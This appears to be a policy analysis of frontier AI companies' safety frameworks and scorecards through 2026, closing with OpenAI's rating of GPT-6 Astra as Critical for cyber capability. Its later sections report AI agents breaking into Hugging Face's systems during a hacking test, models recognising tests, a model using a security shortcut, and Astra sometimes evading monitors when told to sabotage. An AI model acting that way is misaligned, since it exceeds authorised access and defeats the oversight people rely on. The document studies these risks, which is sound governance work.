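Stating the risk tolerance separately from the capability threshold helps a company see when its threshold or safeguards need to change. Suppose a company will accept one additional successful attack every 20 years, and expects a model to pose that much risk when it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. New evidence then suggests that such a model would lead to an additional attack every five years. If the company had written down its tolerance, it would know that it must lower the threshold or strengthen the safeguards. A policy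 containing only the 60% figure would not require either change.

The institute's reading is closer to the Code, which also defines tiers by capability. SaferAI says its criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but leaves closer alignment to future work. For example, its review has no separate criterion for timeline estimates. Neither review can therefore show whether a company complied with the Code.

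The two organisations also classified xAI's figures differently. The institute called xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions a quantitative threshold. SaferAI gave xAI 0% for numerical targets for its deployment safeguards, and wrote that no company had set a measurable target such as a refusal rate above 99%. xAI's limit looks like such a target, though a much looser one. SaferAI may have given it no credit because the criterion requires a target matched to each capability threshold, which xAI had not provided.

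SaferAI ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute's wider index put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes the difference to having scored only the frameworks, where Meta made more explicit commitments to risk modeling and to monitoring released models. The other scorecards also gave credit for safety research and published reports on individual models.

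### The 2026 editions

In its 2026 revision, SaferAI still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy. It mentions but does not score the third version, which Anthropic published in February 2026, after the assessment had closed.

The Future of Life Institute has published two newer editions of its index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on a wider range of safety practices. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, covered eight companies and gave Anthropic the best score in every field. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that the institute found major companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards".

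The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies and has a separate grade for safety frameworks.

| Company | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |

The three main developers finished in the same order as in SaferAI's study. The scales are not comparable, so a B- is not necessarily a better result than 34%, and some of the frameworks had changed in the meantime. A small difference in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's overall score in July was 2.28, and a C+ on the US scale corresponds to 2.3, so its drop to a C is weak evidence of a decline.

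The index also grades risk assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI led that category because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with outside testers. Acceptance criteria are not the main basis for these grades, and a company can test its models thoroughly without deciding how much risk it will accept.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. SaferAI had already found examples in 2025. Between February and August, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. SaferAI notes that weaker public wording does not necessarily mean weaker practice, but outsiders cannot tell if the company does not explain the change.

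### What the scores leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures whether a company has made a commitment without judging the commitment's quality. Anthropic received the only full mark in the study for stating how often it tests its models, by calendar time and by growth in effective compute, even though it had doubled the calendar interval from three months to six in 2024. A company could also earn a high mark for a precise capability threshold set far too high to prevent harm.

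Companies may also fail to do what they have written. xAI committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. Setting criteria in advance should prevent this sequence of events, but a score based only on the August text would not reflect it.

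The opposite error is possible too, since a company may have stricter rules than it publishes. The AI Office, which receives the complete frameworks, might find a tolerance that SaferAI marked as missing. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had no public framework but did have a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The institute also described how OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-5. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model's reasoning version had reached the High threshold, and it reviewed safeguards that outside testers had attacked. SaferAI excluded this kind of evidence because companies publish very different amounts of it, and because a report on one model does not commit a company to repeat the procedure.

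SaferAI acknowledges that its marks involve judgement, especially where a company's wording is ambiguous. Some of its comments are also inconsistent. In its summary, SaferAI praises Google DeepMind for naming three governance bodies, but in its list of changes it notes that version 3.0 of the company's framework removed their names. The Future of Life Institute likewise relied on version 2.0 to describe who makes decisions at Google DeepMind.

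SaferAI's choice of benchmark matters more than these slips. Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both the study and the framework behind its criteria, so companies lost marks for departing from an approach the reviewers had proposed. SaferAI calls the benchmark aspirational and accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field. It also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

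The companies have reasons to keep their commitments flexible. SaferAI cites the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also cites Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argued in early 2026 that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. SaferAI accepts that flexibility may suit a document meant to help a company learn, but it is less suitable for one that regulators and the public are supposed to use to hold the company to account.

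## December 2025 to August 2026: documents written to meet the new rules

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a second safety framework, written for regulators, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

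The EU Code requires a company to give the AI Office its complete framework, but to publish a summary at most. California requires companies to publish their frameworks. Google DeepMind responded to the new rules by revising its existing framework. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and wrote a separate public document for both sets of rules.

### Anthropic's framework for regulators

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework initially covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Covering cyber offence filled a gap, since the Responsible Scaling Policy had never included a threshold for cyberattacks. The framework sets out tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities in these areas and describes Anthropic's safeguards, protection of model weights and response to safety incidents.

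By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the risks it listed in the framework. This was the only one of the Code's four specified risks missing from the December announcement, so Anthropic probably added it with the EU in mind. Anthropic describes the document as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". In these public descriptions, Anthropic names the risks but does not define the tiers or say at which tier a risk becomes unacceptable.

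Anthropic reserved the Responsible Scaling Policy for its own view of best practice, even where it differs from the law. The two documents can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model. A risk Anthropic considers justified under its voluntary policy might be unacceptable under the Code, which would then forbid the company to proceed in Europe.

Anthropic welcomed the California law when it announced the new framework, because the law meant that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, Anthropic openly gave up its own most important voluntary commitment and explained why.

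### A limit that depends on the rest of the industry

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic uses "absolute risk" to mean all the risk a model poses, including any that would exist without the model because attackers could use a competitor's.

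This is the clearest evidence that Anthropic meant its earlier thresholds and safeguards to work together as an acceptance criterion. However, the description is slightly too favorable because it leaves out the footnote on competitors that Anthropic added in October 2024.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table summarises version 3.4, which has been in force since 8 July 2026.

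| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known types of chemical or biological weapon:** significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **New types of chemical or biological weapon:** a substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about RAND's fourth level |
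| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities, their behaviour and how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| **Automated research in key fields:** systems that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers | Research into stronger security, complete records of AI development, alignment tests and public reports | A strong argument that covers users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves |

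The recommendations come closest to an acceptance criterion because they limit how far a model may increase the likelihood of catastrophe, although Anthropic does not define that limit, "significantly more likely". Anthropic also says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet the recommendations on known weapons and misaligned systems. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

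Anthropic also defines the severity of the harm less precisely than before. Its 2023 definition of "catastrophic risk" included figures, but the company now uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves numerical definitions to its compliance documents.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

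In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also gave three practical reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

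Anthropic had responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards early, as it did with Claude Opus 4. That protected its own models but did little to persuade governments and competitors of the danger. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alert them, but an uncertain result was weak evidence.

Anthropic's other reasons were that US politics had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models. For example, it cited RAND's finding that the highest of RAND's five security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by writing easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

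Anthropic believed that having to meet the ASL-3 standard had led it to develop better classifiers against weapons-related requests, and that the standard had proved practical to meet. This supports the case for binding criteria, since the improvement came from a requirement that the company had to meet before release.

The old thresholds had also become awkward to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer in that position has a reason to keep finding that its models are below the threshold, because crossing it could mean costly safeguards or a pause.

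### Risk Reports in place of a fixed limit

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

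An assessment of overall risk is an advance, since none of the three companies had a rule for it in 2025 and the Code requires one. A Risk Report, like the Code's Model Report, also contains the company's reasons for going ahead. But Anthropic has not set a rule in advance for how much risk a given benefit can justify, and its policy has no upper limit on risk like HSE's.

Anthropic may also argue that the marginal risk from its models is small. This argument can make a large difference to a decision. Suppose five companies sell similar models, and attackers use each company's model to carry out 0.08 additional attacks a year, or 0.4 in total. If one company withdrew its model, most of its attackers would switch to a competitor's, and the total would fall only to 0.38. That company's model therefore has an absolute risk of 0.08 attacks a year but a marginal risk of 0.02.

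If the limit is 0.05, the model fails on absolute risk but passes on marginal risk. The other four companies could reach the same conclusion about their own models, so the total risk would stay at 0.4, even though it would fall to zero if all five withdrew. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy and therefore describes industry-wide rules enforced by third parties as the best solution.

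The policy sets extra conditions for using this argument. If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its report must:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- describe the benefits of continuing
- list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

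The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so would presumably judge whether marginal risk had played a major role.

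Board approval makes it harder for executives to rely on competitors' weak safeguards, but it does not limit how much risk the board may accept. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

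If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may drop this requirement once it no longer has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

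Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. This situation led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In version 3.1, from 2 April, it clarified that it might still pause in such cases, and in version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its executives.

Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if Anthropic could do so at similar cost. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

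### GovAI researchers' assessment

Williams and Freund gave a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which they thought made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admitted a high risk but defended the release would attract much less attention.

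They became more positive after closer study. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the footnote on competitors had made the old commitments conditional in principle. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the exception, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

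This is a good argument for honesty, but the new policy does not remove the temptation, because Anthropic can still go ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is small. It must now publish that argument in a report and get its board's approval, which should make a weak argument easier to challenge.

Williams and Freund also identify a change in the starting point. The old policy began with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them. Anthropic now starts with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what competitors do, but under the new one, doubt about their actions favours the weaker safeguards.

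The researchers point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. For example, it moved protection against theft by states from the planned ASL-4 standard to its recommendations for the industry. The researchers welcome the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals, and the Risk Reports, especially because the reports cover models in internal use.

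They are still concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. They suggest adding commitments that would not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

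Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the commitments to pause "implied", according to Williams and Freund. But Anthropic had made them explicitly in its 2023 policy.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 partly addressed the concern about self-assessment by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving a report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have these reviews completed before the board and the trust see the report, but does not yet require this, so an outside opinion may come after the decision.

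Version 3.3, from 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping an expert-backed team to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new threshold requires less severe harm, since it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. But it also requires the model to be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists throughout the design and deployment of the weapon. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work but doesn't remove the need for such a specialist could therefore have crossed only the old threshold.

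In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see them, and the rest receive versions with few redactions. Anthropic must also disclose every redaction in the public version. Two of the four revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research, which became the most important threshold in the autumn.

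### Google DeepMind adds a lower set of levels

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. Its main addition was a set of Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover risks of "significant but not severe" harm. There are two of them:

- **CBRN uplift:** the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm.
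- **Stealth and situational awareness:** the model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control.

The company already used alert thresholds, but these only indicate that a model may be approaching a CCL. A model that reaches a TCL itself poses a risk that the company must reduce to an acceptable level.

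When a model reaches a TCL, Google DeepMind develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the residual risk. A governance body must find that risk acceptable before external release. At a CCL, the company follows the same steps and must also write a safety case. For the stealth TCL, it repeats the risk assessment periodically and considers internal uses that could lead to severe harm, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

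The table sets out when Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable.

| Level reached | Before external release | Before further development |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always acceptable | Always acceptable |
| Misuse TCL or CCL | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" and adequate security | Adequate security |
| Stealth TCL | Acceptable risk of significant harm, or a model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would cause it, and adequate security | Adequate security |
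| AI research CCL | Acceptable risk of severe harm and adequate security | Adequate security |

For the stealth TCL and the AI research CCLs, the conditions for external release also apply to high-risk internal use.

The stealth TCL fills the largest gap in version 3.0, which had no acceptance criteria for misalignment. Because it takes account of what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, Google DeepMind could accept the risk from a model able to evade oversight if it had good evidence that the model would not try. Such evidence is hard to get if the model can tell when it is being tested.

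Google DeepMind also lowered the status of this risk. The stealth TCL is nearly identical to the lower of the two exploratory CCLs for misalignment in version 3.0, but Google DeepMind now classes it as a risk of significant harm, so it does not require a safety case. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the higher exploratory CCL. The only CCLs above the stealth TCL are those for AI research, and a model can be good at deception without being much use to researchers.

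*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a GovAI team member, welcomes the TCLs because they require the company to act before a risk becomes severe. But it calls the stealth TCL "notably vague" and criticizes the framework for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm. If a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 200 people, an outsider could not tell whether the model had reached the TCL or the CCL, and so could not tell whether the company had to write a safety case.

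The word "acceptable" has the same problem. The framework's glossary refers readers to the TCLs and CCLs for acceptable levels of residual risk, but these describe what a model can do without safeguards. Google DeepMind lists largely the same considerations as in version 3.0 and still does not specify how they combine or what result would stop a release.

Google DeepMind now recommends stricter security for the misuse CCLs. Its "Security Level 2+" consists of RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Examples include background checks, teams dedicated to insider risk and a constant search for intruders. Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened its requirements on insiders in May 2025. Google DeepMind can still accept a lower level, however, because it kept the exceptions from version 3.0.

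Two other passages reduce how much the framework fixes in advance. Google DeepMind may choose specific safeguards only once a model has reached a level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. It may also change an alert threshold that a model triggers while still far from the CCL. This is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, but because the company has not published the size of the safety buffer, outsiders cannot tell whether a change corrects the threshold or shrinks the buffer.

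The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the decision to keep a single framework and considers the separate documents at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. A single text makes it easier to see which rules apply. The review also notes that the new governance section does not state who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

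OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The document is OpenAI's complete framework under California's rules, but in the EU it is the "publicly available summary" of a Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires OpenAI to give to the AI Office in full. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is much higher, starting at thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

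HSE's rule for large accidents starts at almost the same death toll but also sets a maximum frequency, which OpenAI does not. OpenAI does not publish its estimates of the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but it reports making them, so it has at least some of the information it would need to set such a limit.

OpenAI defines three tiers for each of these risks.

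| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help no better than public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
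| CBRN | Little more than a search engine offers, or minor help for experts | Meaningfully helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of test and monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control |

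For cyber offence and CBRN, tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. Tier 1 roughly corresponds to the Low and Medium levels that OpenAI abolished in 2025. The upper CBRN tiers exclude nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI argues that secret information and scarce materials are major obstacles to making a nuclear weapon, and that it cannot fully study the risk without classified information.

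The loss-of-control tiers are mostly new, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. They are difficult to test for because a model reaches tier 2 partly by being able to evade evaluations. If a test finds no sign of that ability, the model may lack it or may be using it to evade the test. OpenAI's examples suggest a partial solution. Testers can instruct a model to underperform, or give it an incentive to exploit gaps in monitoring, and then check whether they notice when it does. This measures the ability to deceive without waiting for a model to deceive on its own.

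OpenAI has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand, partly because influence operations involve coordinated campaigns. Monitoring may often be the better safeguard, but the Code still requires tiers for this risk. OpenAI may have included them in the full framework it gives to the AI Office.

### How OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk

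The Frontier Governance Framework has a separate section on accepting systemic risk. OpenAI first runs tests with preset pass marks to indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score is not proof. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as attacks by human experts and more expensive outside evaluations, and makes a "holistic judgment".

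Next, OpenAI considers the probability and scale of the harm that could remain after safeguards. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model unless additional measures "sufficiently minimize risk". If the risk is acceptable, it may approve the model for release, internal use and further development. It documents its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The Code requires nearly the same statement in a Model Report.

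The procedure follows the Code closely, but it is as circular as Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI accepts a risk if its level is acceptable and does not define an acceptable level. The tiers do not define it either, since OpenAI does not state which tier would be unacceptable without safeguards, or how strong the safeguards must be at tier 2 or tier 3. An outsider who knew that a model was in the second cyber tier could not predict whether OpenAI would release it.

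OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not specify their size. It still treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It also gives the example of having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but it does not make this a rule for every uncertain case. The framework's sections on risk assessment, acceptance and tiers contain no estimate of when a model will pass the next tier.

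These omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI has broken the Code, because the Code does not require a public summary to include margins, timeline estimates or even tiers.

### The three frameworks at the end of August 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that the companies' updated frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The institute also advised Anthropic to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0 of its framework.

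The table below compares the public texts with the seven elements, using the same format as the end-of-2024 table. Anthropic's marks are for version 3.4 of its voluntary policy, with the Frontier Compliance Framework counted only for the risks it covers. Its tiers and safeguards may deserve higher marks. "Unknown" means a company has not published something it may have given to the AI Office.

Anthropic's mark for proceeding only if risk is acceptable falls because version 3.4 requires a delay only in certain situations, which it defines by competitors' progress and safeguards. Anthropic also loses its mark for a safety margin because the new policy omits the rule that a model counts as over the threshold when its status is uncertain, although the company reports having followed that rule in practice.

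OpenAI's mark on proceeding is based on its Frontier Governance Framework. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, its rules on accepting risk make no exception for what competitors do. The framework forbids deployment when risk is above the acceptable level more clearly than it forbids further development.

| Element | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
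|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tiers | Partly met: four thresholds, with cyberattacks and manipulation covered only in the compliance framework | Partly met: three tiers for each of three risks, none worked out for manipulation | Partly met: every specified risk covered, manipulation only by an exploratory CCL |
| 2. Decision rule | Partly met: overall risk weighed against benefits, with no upper limit | Partly met: residual risk within undefined "acceptable levels", no rule for overall risk | Partly met: conditions for every level, "acceptable" undefined, no rule for overall risk |
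| 3. Justification | Partly met: public reasons in Risk Reports, which may rely on marginal risk | Unknown: documented for each model, but not in the public framework | Partly met: reasons for CCLs and security levels |
| 4. Safety margin | Not met in the voluntary policy | Partly met: test results count as a lower bound, size of margin unknown | Partly met: alert thresholds and a buffer, size unknown |
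| 5. Safeguards for each tier | Partly met: firm for known weapons, mostly recommendations for more capable models | Unknown: general safeguards published, but not matched to tiers | Partly met: security for each CCL, other safeguards sometimes chosen later |
| 6. Timeline estimates | Unknown: none in the voluntary policy | Unknown: none published with the tiers | Unknown: none published |
| 7. Proceeding only if risk is acceptable | Partly met: delay required only in certain competitive situations | Met for release, less explicit for development | Partly met: firm for release, dependent only on security for development |

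## Autumn 2026: models reach the highest thresholds

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It released the model two days later. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

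A model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity can, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The Preparedness Framework then requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place during development as well as before release, and to halt development until it has specified protections that meet a Critical standard.

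| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents taking a hacking test break into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI then pauses some of its largest training runs for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and finds its safeguards sufficient for release |
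| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical |

OpenAI gave the first warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which it published the morning after reaching that conclusion. OpenAI gathered more evidence over the next three and a half weeks.

Much of this evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected the model had partly memorised the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it.

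OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and told it to break in. They supervised the model but could not offer it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to compromise a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user account, it gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

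The results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system are also a small sample for a threshold that refers to "many" systems. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue for a rating of High, but it chose the stricter rating.

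Later evidence supports that choice. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026) reports that both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

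The conditions favoured the models because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards, so its result supports OpenAI's rating but is not evidence of how much risk remains with them on.

### Did a written rule decide the release?

The Critical threshold led OpenAI to encrypt saved versions of Astra, restrict access to them, monitor every internal task in which the model used tools, and require it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI paused any internal work that did not comply. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

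It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. The two-week pause was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger runs. This partial halt would satisfy the framework if OpenAI had already specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But the system card describes the protections OpenAI built for Astra and does not set a general standard for Critical models.

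The test for release was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders decided that they did, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Both the leaders and the group relied on an internal report, which is summarized in the public system card.

OpenAI considered two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm: an attacker might misuse it, or the model might take harmful action that nobody had authorised. For misuse, it examined three scenarios:

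- a self-spreading attack on widely deployed software
- the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars

The evidence that Astra resists misuse is fairly strong. It refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts aimed at cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. The attempts were designed to defeat earlier models, and the test excluded the separate filters OpenAI uses in its products. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get help with exploits, which the company then addressed.

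OpenAI also relied heavily on restricting access. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals, it completed 92%. The remaining risk therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI approves the right people and whether attackers can take over their accounts. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to expand access later.

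The evidence on unauthorised action is weaker. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut through the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in 8.8% of a set of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use.

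OpenAI's second layer of defence is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. When testers told it how to write, for example in alternating capitals, it complied in 61% of medium-length cases, up from 16%. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to commit sabotage. OpenAI notes that it mostly observed this when it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall. The monitor may still become less effective as models improve, a possibility that a safety margin under the Code must cover.

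OpenAI published many test results but did not say what result would have blocked the release. An outsider cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have been enough, or how likely OpenAI considers each of its three scenarios. Astra needed stronger protection under the written threshold, but the company's leaders judged how much was enough.

### No higher cyber tier in the public framework

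The Critical threshold is almost identical to Tier 3 for cyber offence in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators. The only notable difference is that Tier 3 specifies that the model finding and exploiting unknown flaws is "tool-augmented". OpenAI tested Astra with tools, so meeting the Critical threshold should also put it in Tier 3.

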